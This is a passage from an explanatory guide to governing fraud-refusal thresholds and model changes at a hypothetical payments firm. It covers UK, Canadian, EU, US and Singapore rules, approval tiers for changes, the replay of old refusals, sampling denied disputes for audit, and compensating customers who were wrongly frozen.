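### The UK, Canada and the EU

The UK equivalent of SR 26-2 is *SS1/23* (2023), issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. *SS1/23* sets out five principles on identifying models, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently and limiting their risks. The principles apply only to banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, so they do not cover a UK card issuer without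 that permission.

The PRA comes closer than the US agencies to settling whether model controls should apply to rules. It expects the firms it covers to consider applying their model controls to complex rules that materially affect business decisions, even if the rules don't count as models.

Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23* (2023) notes that a firm must give responsibility for its whole framework for managing model risk to the most suitable senior manager, meaning someone in a post that needs the regulator's approval. If a firm breaks the rules in an area for which a senior manager is responsible, regulators can fine that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, for example, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over his oversight of a supplier in a failed IT migration. That case didn't involve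 a score, but it suggests that an executive could also be held responsible for a threshold set by a vendor.

Canada's financial supervisor published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes judgemental assumptions alongside statistical techniques, so firms in Canada will find it harder to argue that a threshold chosen by judgement is separate from the model. Firms are to rate the risk of each model and match their controls to the rating.

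The EU has the most exact rules for grading a change, but they apply to the credit-risk models that banks use to calculate capital, not to refusals. Under a 2014 regulation, a bank needs its supervisor's permission for a change that cuts risk-weighted assets, the figure behind its capital requirement, by at least 15% for the loans the model covers or 1.5% for the whole group. A cut of at least 5% for the loans covered requires advance notice, and the bank can report most smaller changes afterwards. Some types of change need permission regardless of their effect on risk-weighted assets. The European Banking Authority has been working on a replacement for the regulation, so the percentages may change.

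Two other rules in that regulation would be useful to anyone who governs a threshold. A bank may not split a material change into several smaller ones, and when in doubt it must choose the more serious category. Alder would have to judge how serious a change is by its effect on customers, since capital figures would reflect almost nothing that matters about a false decline.

### A request to lower the threshold

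Suppose the fraud manager of Alder's euro business asks to lower the threshold from 0.24 to 0.05. The manager states in the request that the change would stop 400 more frauds a month, worth €76,000, and refuse 5,100 more legitimate payments. At €10 each, those refusals would cost €51,000, so Alder would gain €25,000 a month. At €60 each, they would cost €306,000, and Alder would lose €230,000 a month.

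| Figure in the request | Who should challenge it | What they should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 400 more frauds stopped | Model validators | Have the disputes for the test period arrived? Do analysts already stop some of these frauds? |
| €190 lost per missed fraud | Finance | Are frauds that score between 0.05 and 0.24 as large as the average? |
| 5,100 more legitimate payments refused | Second-line risk and compliance staff | Who are these customers, and how often would the same person meet a refusal? |
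| €10 per false decline | Complaints and customer service | How many customers phone, leave or lose something because of a refusal? |
| No extra workload | Operations | Who will answer the calls? |

The answer to each question could change the result. If frauds in that range average €120 instead of €190, stopping all 400 saves €48,000, and the change loses money even at €10 per false decline. If analysts already stop 100 of them, the new threshold stops only 300 more, and the gain at €10 per false decline falls to €6,000, before any saving on analysts' time.

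The 5,100 figure is more reliable than most in this field because Alder currently approves payments that score between 0.05 and 0.24 and can see how they turn out. But a request to raise the threshold would involve payments that Alder now refuses, and it could learn how many of those are honest only from the hold-out group. The second line should therefore require good outcome data for a request to lower the threshold, and accept wider margins of error for a request to raise it.

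It should also put the figure in terms a non-specialist can picture. If false declines were spread evenly, a customer who pays by card 40 times a month would now have one about every 18 months. At 0.05, she would have one about every four months, and some customers would have them far more often.

The two teams disagree about whether Alder should count its customers' losses at all, so more evidence won't settle the choice between €10 and €60. Neither the fraud manager nor the complaints manager is senior enough to decide this, so the firm's executives should decide it once, in writing, before anyone asks for a particular threshold. If the executives decide that only the €10 counts, they should be prepared to defend that to a regulator or a journalist.

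The request also includes only two thresholds, 0.05 and 0.24, although the right one may lie between them. If the executives settled on €30, for example, the cost formula would give a threshold of about 0.14. The second line should send the request back and ask for at least one value in between.

A complete request would contain:

1. the current and proposed thresholds, what happens to a customer above them, and which products, countries and customer groups they apply to;
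2. the reason for the change, and the expected result of doing nothing or choosing a value in between;
3. the extra frauds stopped and extra honest customers refused, each with a range and the dates of the test data;
4. the cost of a false decline that the new threshold implies, next to the figure the executives approved;
5. the effect on each large customer group, and on people whom a refusal would hurt most;
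6. the effect on the review queue, phone calls and letters giving reasons;
7. the start date, the results that would stop the change, and the threshold to go back to;
8. the names of the people who asked, challenged and approved, with any objection that remains.

It is easy to forget that changing the threshold may also change the main reasons given in refusal letters. A US lender that explains refusals by comparing applicants with those who only just passed has a new comparison group as soon as the threshold moves.

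### Matching the approval to the change

A firm that sent every adjustment through this procedure would be slow to respond to fraud, and its staff would soon find ways around the procedure. Alder could sort changes like this:

| Type of change | Who approves | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Within agreed limits | The threshold owner | Entered in the log the same day |
| Beyond the limits, for the same use and customers | The owner, with the second line's written agreement | Full request; introduced in stages |
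| New use, product or customer group | The joint committee | Separate cost figures and test results for that use or group |
| Emergency | The fraud manager on duty | Lapses after 72 hours; someone else must approve any extension; full review afterwards |

The executives can set the owner's limits by approving a range for the cost of a false decline. If they settle on €50 to €70 and a missed fraud still costs €190, the threshold can move between about 0.21 and 0.27. They can then discuss harm, which everyone present can judge, and use the formula to work out the score. When the size of the average fraud changes, the limits change too.

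A second limit should cap the effect of a change, because equal steps in the score can affect very different numbers of people. Lowering a threshold from 0.08 to 0.05 is likely to catch many more honest customers than lowering it from 0.83 to 0.80. Alder might let the owner increase false declines by up to 10%, or 140 a month. The increase must be measured from the last threshold that went through a full review. If the count restarted after each change, six increases of 10% would raise false declines by 77% without the second line seeing any of them. The EU's ban on splitting changes addresses the same problem.

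The move from 0.24 to 0.05 is far outside both limits because it would more than quadruple false declines. If the fraud manager and the second line can't agree, the executive above both decides, and the log records who disagreed and why. If the second line hasn't stopped a change in several years, the requests may all have been sound, but someone should check whether they were.

New uses go to the committee because the old costs no longer apply. An engineer could easily reuse the euro business's card-refusal threshold of 0.24 for account freezes, which need a threshold of about 0.76. New groups of customers go to the committee because the score may not mean the same thing for them. The OCC's 1997 bulletin accepted that a bank entering a new market might use an existing scorecard as a second-best solution, if it first considered whether the populations were compatible and did a fuller analysis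 before using the scorecard or soon after, for example within three months. The committee could sensibly attach the same conditions to its approval.

Emergency changes need a separate rule because waiting can be expensive. SR 26-2 recognises that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before validating it, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. An automatic expiry is the most useful limit, because someone then has to decide whether to renew a temporary measure that might otherwise be forgotten. Bank of America relied on its fraud filter for 253 days, and with a 72-hour expiry someone would have had to renew it about 84 times.

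An emergency threshold can lose money even if it lasts only three days. In an ordinary three-day period, a threshold of 0.05 would stop about 40 more frauds, worth €7,600, and refuse 510 more honest payments, which cost €30,600 at €60 each. The emergency threshold is worthwhile only if the attack adds at least 120 frauds in that range of scores. A duty manager can't know on a Friday night whether the attack is that large, but by Monday the person deciding on an extension should have a fair idea.

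### Changes that never reach an approver

The scheme fails if people can change who gets refused without changing the threshold. Before it releases any change, Alder should replay a fixed month of old payments through the whole system, including rules and review settings. If the difference in refusals exceeds the owner's limits, the change needs the same approval as a new threshold.

Retraining is the most common way this happens. The OCC's bulletin gives the example of a scorecard where a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later meant only 30. The scorecard still ranks applicants correctly, so its developers can call it valid. But the chance of a bad account at 200 has roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%, so a bank that keeps its cut-off at 200 has loosened its lending without deciding to.

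To fix this, the FDIC's manual describes recalibrating the scores so that the old cut-off keeps its meaning. But the recalibrated model can still refuse different people. Alder's old and new models might each refuse 2,500 payments but agree on only 2,000 of them. The new model would then refuse 500 payments that the old one approved, and approve 500 that the old one refused, without changing the monthly total. The 2011 guidance recommended testing both versions against actual outcomes, which for Alder would mean checking whether the 500 newly refused payments contain more fraud than the 500 newly approved ones.

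Some models retrain themselves every week, and each update looks minor. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) reports that the PRA expects firms to assess the combined effect of such changes over a sufficiently long period. A model whose refusals grew by 1% a week would refuse 68% more customers after a year.

If Alder uses a vendor's score, it may not know when the vendor updates the model. Its contract should require notice of each update and two weeks in which the vendor scores the same payments with both versions. Vendors that update their models continuously may resist this. Alder would then have to rely on monitoring the number of refusals. The euro business averages about 83 a day, so a jump to 120 the day after an update would be easy to notice. However, this check would miss an update that changed which people were refused but not how many.

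New fixed rules deserve the same suspicion as threshold changes, particularly when they come from a fraud team that has just failed to get a lower threshold. Suppose the team adds a rule that refuses 800 payments a month, 300 of which the score already refuses. The rule should be judged only on the other 500, which include 40 frauds. That is a fraud rate of 8%, well below the 24% that justifies a refusal by score. The rule saves €7,600 and costs €27,600 in false declines, at €60 each. An emergency rule should expire like an emergency threshold, because fraud teams add rules much more readily than they remove them.

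The review band is the easiest of these to overlook because changes to it look like staffing decisions. In Alder's original card business, analysts review payments scoring 0.05 to 0.30. If operations is short of people, it can raise the lower limit to 0.10, so that payments scoring 0.05 to 0.10 go through unchecked and Alder misses more fraud. Or it can lower the threshold for automatic refusal from 0.30 to 0.20. Only the second option turns away more honest customers, and it should need the threshold owner's approval even if the request comes from whoever schedules the analysts.

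## Showing the risk function that oversight works

Suppose Alder's risk team wants to know whether the euro business refuses only the customers it means to refuse. The fraud team sends the threshold policy, a year of committee minutes, the reviewers' training records and a dashboard with every indicator green. These documents prove that Alder has controls, but not that the controls ever stopped a wrongful refusal.

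| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of threshold changes | A policy and signed minutes | Requests that the second line sent back, and a live threshold that matches the approved one |
| Human review | A procedure and training records | Refusals that reviewers corrected in time, and planted mistakes they caught |
| Monitoring | A dashboard | The date of each alarm and what the firm changed afterwards |
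| Decision records | A retention policy | An old refusal that staff can reproduce |
| Disputes | A complaints procedure | A random sample of rejected disputes that hold up when someone else investigates them |

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, drew the same distinction for US insurance regulators in August. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), he called a dashboard that never leads to any change weak evidence. When a model drifts, he would check whether the company adjusted a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review. He would also ask for an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process.

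A firm that refuses 2,500 payments a month can always find one case that an analyst handled well. The second line should therefore ask how many such cases there are, then choose a few itself from the full list.

### Six measures and how they mislead

Alder could track six measures for its euro business, which also freezes about 300 accounts a month. The limits below are illustrative, and they matter less than giving each measure one owner and agreeing on the action before anyone sees the figures.

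| Measure | Owner | Limit | Action when it is passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated false declines | Threshold owner | More than 1,540 a month, averaged over a year | Return to the last fully reviewed settings unless the second line agrees otherwise |
| Reversal rate and share who complain | Head of complaints | More than half of complaints succeed, or the share who complain falls by a third in a quarter | Re-investigate 50 undisputed freezes and try out the complaints route |
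| Overrides | Head of the analyst team | Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted mistakes | Cut the daily caseload and test again |
| Time to restore access | Operations manager | More than one innocent customer in 20 waits over 48 hours | Add reviewers, and limit new freezes to payments to new payees |
| Drift | Lead data scientist | Fraud among payments scoring 0.20 to 0.24 leaves the range 15–30% | Recalibrate the score; the threshold owner sets interim limits |
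| Differences between groups | Head of compliance | A large group's estimated false decline rate is over 1.5 times the average for two quarters | Find the cause, and send that group's borderline refusals to a person |

The hold-out group is the best source for the first measure and gives an estimate of 1,400 false declines a month. An estimate from a single month could easily range from 1,050 to 1,750, so a monthly alarm would often go off for no reason. A year's sample narrows the range to about 1,300 to 1,500. The fraud team could instead count the refused payments that customers later confirm as genuine, but that number falls whenever Alder sends fewer confirmation messages.

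A reversal rate can fall because complaining has become harder. Suppose Alder freezes 300 customers' accounts each month, and 45 of those customers are innocent. In one month 30 customers complain and 18 get their accounts back, a reversal rate of 60%. Alder then replaces its online complaint form with a phone line. The next month 10 complain and 3 succeed, so the rate falls to 30%. The system appears more accurate, but complaints have corrected only 3 of the 45 wrongful freezes, down from 18. The head of complaints should report the numbers of freezes, complaints and reversals together, and occasionally have someone pose as a customer with a frozen account and try to complain.

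Average times for restoring access usually leave out customers who are still waiting. Suppose 30 innocent customers get their accounts back after one day and 10 after five days, while another five have waited 40 days so far. The average for closed cases is two days. Including the five open cases raises it to more than six days, and it will keep rising while they wait. Alder should report the slowest cases and the number still open, and measure each wait from the freeze, not from the customer's first complaint.

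A common measure of drift, the population stability index, can miss a doubling of refusals. It compares the share of cases in each score band at launch, *b*, with the share now, *a*:

index = sum over all bands of (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*).

By convention, analysts treat an index below 0.1 as little change. Alder refuses 0.25% of payments. If that doubled to 0.5%, the refusal band would add only 0.0025 × ln 2, or about 0.002, to the index. The index was designed for uses such as loan applications, where no band is so small. It also can't detect a change in how much fraud there is at a given score. Alder therefore bases its limit on actual fraud among payments just below the threshold, which it approves and can follow up, and counts refusals separately each day.

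The hold-out sample is too small to compare smaller groups precisely. A group that accounts for 5% of refusals would provide only about 30 hold-out payments a year, enough to estimate its share of false declines to within 18 percentage points. Comparing total refusals avoids the small sample but can mislead, because criminals may steal more cards from one group than from another. To get a larger sample, Alder could let through more of the smaller group's refused payments for a few months, or pool several years of data.

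Override reports need to show the direction of overrides as well as their rate. If a team overrides 6% of proposals in both January and June, the rate alone won't show that it switched from releasing frozen accounts to mostly freezing accounts the system would have left alone.

The risk function should be able to calculate all six measures from the case records. If it gets only the fraud team's monthly chart, it can't tell whether the 40-day cases are missing.

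### Replaying an old refusal

An auditor picks a refusal from last March. Alder loads the inputs it saved that day, along with the model version, threshold and rules then in force, and runs the payment again. The score and action should be the same. A tiny difference in the score is acceptable, since calculations can vary between computers, but a payment that Alder refused at 0.2401 and now approves at 0.2399 counts as a failure. So does a payment that Alder can't replay because an input is missing.

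A successful replay is good evidence that the record is complete and that the approved model and threshold were in use, but it is no evidence that the refusal was right. Bank of America's fraud filter was a fixed rule, so with complete records, a replay would have reproduced all 188,000 of its wrongful rejections.

The test is also easy to pass by mistake, because every case will match if the replay program reads the saved score instead of recalculating it. The auditor can check for this by changing one input, such as the amount, and seeing whether the score changes. Replays need little staff time, so Alder can replay every refusal from chosen days, including those just before and after a model change, when the wrong version is most likely to have been live.

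Alder also checks for refusals missing from its records. Each month it adds up the refusals made by score, by fixed rule and by analysts, and compares the total with the number of declines it sent to the card network. If the records show 2,900 refusals and the network received 3,040 declines, some other part of the system refused 140 payments that month, and no approver was ever asked to approve those refusals.

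Generative AI makes replay harder because the same case can produce different answers. If an AI agent reviewed the freeze, Alder has to save the agent's instructions, the documents it retrieved, the tools it used and the model version. Even with these records, the auditor should run the case perhaps 20 times. If the agent keeps the freeze in 13 runs and lifts it in seven, the customer's access depended partly on chance. The auditor would have missed this by stopping after one run that reproduced the original answer.

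An agent's permissions need a separate test. Imsirovic told the regulators that an insurer should be able to show that it has tested what an agent is allowed to do, that it logs each action, and that someone can stop the process and return it to a safe state. He cited the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the number of servers that let agents execute payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. The institute also found that giving models ten times as much computation on simulated cyberattacks improved their performance by 59% without retraining. So an agent can become more capable while the version number in the bank's inventory stays the same. Alder can test the limits safely by telling a copy of the agent to release an account it has no authority to release.

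### Re-investigating refusals nobody disputed

Investigating some refusals again gives better evidence of whether they were right. Sonbuchner, the Federal Reserve examiner, advised banks in 2025 to do this for disputes over electronic transfers. The compliance department takes a sample of customers' error notices that the bank denied. For each one, it checks that staff reviewed all the relevant information in the bank's records and that their findings met the bank's burden of proof.

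Under the second check, the auditor should count a denial as an error if the file doesn't establish that the customer authorised the withdrawal, even if she did make it.

Suppose Alder's US debit card business denies 6,000 disputes a year, and an auditor re-investigates 300 chosen at random. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

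upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 cases, the limit is 0.99%. If at least 1% of denials were wrong, fewer than one in 20 samples of this size would contain no errors. The limit is roughly 3/*n*, which gives 1% for 300 cases and 0.5% for 600. A sample with no errors is a good result, but it is compatible with as many as 60 wrongly denied customers a year.

Finding six errors would put the best estimate at 2%, or 120 customers, with a 95% range of about 0.7% to 4.3%, or 44 to 258 customers. If Alder had set a limit of 1%, it would have little reason to wait, even though the fraud team could correctly point out that a true rate of exactly 1% would produce six or more errors in about one sample in 12. Alder would already owe six people money, and the most likely number of others is 114.

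The auditor then reads the six files. If five of them come from the 60 sampled disputes that Alder's false-claim model scored above 0.90, the error rate is about 8% for those disputes and 0.4% for the rest. About 1,200 of the year's denials would fall in the high-scoring group, with perhaps 100 errors among them. Alder should then re-investigate all 1,200, which would take 600 hours at half an hour each. Sonbuchner suggests extra training for investigators if the test shows that they aren't following the rules. Training would help next year's customers, but it wouldn't repay the 100 or so who had been wrongly denied.

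Several things can make a clean sample less reassuring than the formula implies:

- The fraud team replaces missing files with complete ones. If 12 of the 300 files are missing, the auditor should count them as 12 failures, or 4%.
- The auditor misses mistakes too. If she catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 2%. Alder can find out by planting some known errors in the sample.
- The errors all come from one weekend. If a faulty rule wrongly denied 30 disputes before someone removed it, a random sample of 300 would miss all 30 about one time in five. Alder needs a separate sample after each significant change.
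- The team keeps enlarging the sample until the error rate looks acceptable. It should fix the size in advance.

Account freezes are harder to re-investigate, because the customer may hold the evidence. Suppose Alder samples 300 of the year's 3,600 freezes, most of which nobody disputed. It reaches 240 customers and finds that 36 of them, or 15%, were innocent. The rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 60 was innocent, to 32%, if all of them were. Those 60 may include fraudsters avoiding contact and honest customers who gave up and moved to another bank. Alder should try to reach a random 20 of them through a different channel before it reports a figure.

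Some wrongful freezes are an expected result of the policy. Alder freezes accounts at scores of 0.76 and above, and if the scores are right, about 15% of the customers it freezes will be innocent. If an audit finds that 15% of frozen customers were innocent, the system is working as approved, and the executives can reconsider whether they should have approved it. If the audit finds 30%, the scores or the process have gone wrong.

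An auditor can establish whether a lender had a refused applicant's income right, applied its own policy and gave her the true reasons in its letter, even though the loan was never made and has no outcome to check.

### What supervisors and other outsiders ask for

Outside parties increasingly ask about the same matters, though few of them ask for results.

| Source | Status in early December 2026 | Generative AI and agents |
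|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on firms that use high-risk AI | Law, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 | Covered if the use is high-risk, such as credit scoring |
| NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement | Optional for state regulators; the plan was to adopt it at the NAIC's Fall National Meeting | Covered, with separate columns in the August draft |
| Treasury-linked AI risk framework, US | Published in 2026; voluntary | Based on a general AI framework, so not tied to one kind of model |
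| FCA's Consumer Duty, UK | In force since July 2023 | Covered, because the duty concerns customers' outcomes |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Issued on 7 October 2026; apply in stages from October 2027 | Expressly covered |

Under the AI Act, a firm that uses an AI system is its deployer. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A lender that deleted its logs after six months couldn't replay a refusal from eight months ago.

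If a financial institution is subject to governance rules under EU financial services law, complying with those rules counts as meeting the AI Act's monitoring duty. This avoids duplication, but it also means the act adds no new test of whether a bank's monitoring works.

Lenders that use AI to score people's creditworthiness, and life and health insurers that use it to assess risk and set prices, must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the law firm Steptoe, the assessment must cover, among other things, who is likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, the human oversight, and what the lender or insurer will do if the harms occur. Because the assessment is written before launch, it can only be a forecast, but a lender could make it more useful by including numbers, such as how many creditworthy applicants it expects to refuse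 each month, and comparing them with the results a year later.

These duties don't apply to a model that only detects financial fraud, so Alder's freezes would remain outside them.

US insurance regulators are developing a common set of questions about AI. The NAIC renamed the set from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* notes that it is not a certification, a rating or a new law. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began a pilot in March that was to run through September, according to minutes of the NAIC committee in charge.

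The August draft has four exhibits. Exhibit A counts an insurer's AI systems by activity, such as claims, fraud or prior authorisation, and separately counts the models that directly affect consumers. Those include models that only "augment" a decision, so a fraud referral model would count even if a person makes every denial. Exhibit B covers governance, Exhibit C high-risk models and Exhibit D data.

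The narrative version of Exhibit B includes some good questions about whether there is a human in the loop, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, whether it cut staff when it introduced the system, and how it assesses whether an AI system's actions can be reversed. But an insurer answers by describing its process, and none of the questions requires it to report how many claims it wrongly refused. Regulators may add their own questions, and an examiner could usefully request a random sample of denials.

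For US financial firms more widely, a partnership linked to the Treasury published the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that it adapts for finance a voluntary 2023 framework from the standards agency NIST. A firm's answers to a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI determine how many of 230 control objectives are relevant to it. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the partnership's description of the framework as "industry-led", with input from more than 100 financial institutions.

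The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that many of the controls specify an owner and evidence that should withstand an audit, and that state regulators look to such guidance when deciding what good practice is. The framework also fills a gap for banks, because the federal supervisors' model guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Can’t Outsource Judgment to Algorithms* describes a wider move towards "decision-level accountability", in which banks must show how a system produced a particular output. This is a trade publication's reading, but a bank that can replay its refusals would be ready for that requirement.

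The FCA's Consumer Duty already requires UK firms to monitor the outcomes their retail customers get, including whether some groups do worse than others. The board must review a report on these outcomes at least once a year. A firm can't satisfy the duty with a policy document, and the duty applies whether a clerk, a scorecard or an AI agent refused the customer.

Singapore has the newest guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that they apply to all financial institutions there and to all forms of AI. The requirements on oversight and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls a year later. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) announces a toolkit that firms can use to prepare, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore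 developed with 24 banks, insurers and other partners.

### Finding and repaying everyone affected

One of these checks will eventually reveal a bad threshold. Suppose an engineer at Alder sets the threshold for account freezes at 0.24, the value for card payments, instead of 0.76. Three weeks later, the operations manager notices that freezes have risen more than fivefold. Alder has frozen 1,150 accounts in that time, and only 70 customers have complained.

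Alder's first steps are to restore the correct threshold and stop its systems from deleting records from the period. It then has to find the affected customers in those records, because the list of complaints would miss most of them. Replaying all 1,150 freezes at 0.76 shows 210 would have happened anyway. The other 940 customers lost access only because of the mistake. According to their scores, about 570 are innocent.

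Alder should restore access before working out compensation. Of the 940 customers, 600 score below 0.40, and Alder can restore their access the same day. Reviewing the other 340 at ten minutes each takes 57 hours, so five analysts could finish in two days. During the review, Alder can limit the block on those customers to transfers to new payees. It shouldn't make innocent people send in identity documents to undo its own error, as U.S. Bank's customers had to.

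Alder also has to reverse any other actions it took because of the mistaken freezes. It may have recorded fraud markers that other banks can see, or refused a customer's loan because her account was frozen. It has to remove the mistaken freezes from its training data too, where they might be labelled as confirmed fraud. Otherwise its next model will learn to flag the same kind of customer.

For compensation, Alder can start from its own estimate that a wrongful freeze does €600 of harm, which comes to €342,000 for 570 people. It doesn't know exactly who the 570 are, so the fairest solution is to pay all 940 except those it can show committed fraud, without waiting for them to apply, and to let anyone with larger losses claim more. Banks often get even simple corrections wrong. Sonbuchner reports that examiners have found institutions that refunded a disputed transfer but left out the lost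 interest or the fees the error caused, such as an overdraft charge.

A wrongly refused borrower is harder to compensate. She may have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere for a year at 14% when Alder would have charged 8%, and so paid about €600 more in interest. Alder can invite her to reapply, and can pay her the difference if she shows it the other loan. If she gave up on buying the car, Alder has no way to calculate her loss.

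A UK firm must tell the FCA promptly about a significant breach of its rules, and the Consumer Duty requires the firm to put right foreseeable harm it has caused, whether or not the customer complains. From December 2027, a lender in the EU will have to report serious incidents involving a high-risk credit model. In the US, whether a bank must report a bad threshold depends on the law it broke and on who supervises it. Whatever the reporting rules require, Alder's executives should see a short weekly list showing how many affected customers the firm has identified, reached, restored and paid, and how many remain.

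### Does all this become paperwork?

Many people in the industry expect this kind of evidence to amount mostly to paperwork. One trade association, in the NAIC's collected comments on an earlier draft of its questions, called the exhibit on data an "overly burdensome manual process" and wanted it removed. The August draft still included it. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that regulators don't have to use the questions, but an insurer that receives them can't easily decline.

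If a firm adopted all 230 objectives in the Treasury-linked framework and spent one hour per quarter on evidence for each, the work would take 920 hours a year, about half of a full-time job. In that time, an analyst could review 5,520 refusals at ten minutes each. For a small lender, those reviews might well protect customers better than the evidence would.

Firms can also produce paperwork about a control instead of making the control work. Imsirovic told the NAIC that the answer he hears most often from insurers is that a human is in the loop. He mostly hears this in conversation and hasn't seen much documentation. An insurer could satisfy a request for documents by writing a 40-page policy on human review, while still giving reviewers the same 72 seconds per case. Once managers know which figures the risk team watches, they can improve those figures without helping customers, as Alder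 did when it made complaints harder to file.

These are good arguments against collecting descriptions of controls, but much weaker ones against re-investigating a sample of refusals, which can reveal that the firm owes a customer money. A firm short of staff should keep the tests that can reveal a failure and cut back on the rest.

A firm can check whether the evidence changes decisions. The second line could list every alarm from the past year, with the number of days until someone acted and what they did. If Alder exceeded its limit on restoring access in four months out of 12 and the minutes each time read "noted", the measure isn't changing decisions. Before opening the next report, the committee could also write down what result would make it raise the threshold. If it can't name one, it has probably already decided to leave the threshold alone.

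Counting changes is a limited measure because managers can make trivial ones to look responsive. A firm with several similar products could measure the effect on customers by introducing the tests in a randomly chosen half of the products first, then comparing how quickly customers in each half regain access to wrongly frozen accounts. With only a handful of products, the result would be rough.

An alarm that has never gone off is harder to judge, since the system may have had no serious fault. The second line could test the alarm by simulating a fault: feed the monitoring system a copy of last month's data with 200 extra freezes added, tell only the head of audit, and measure how long it takes before somebody calls.
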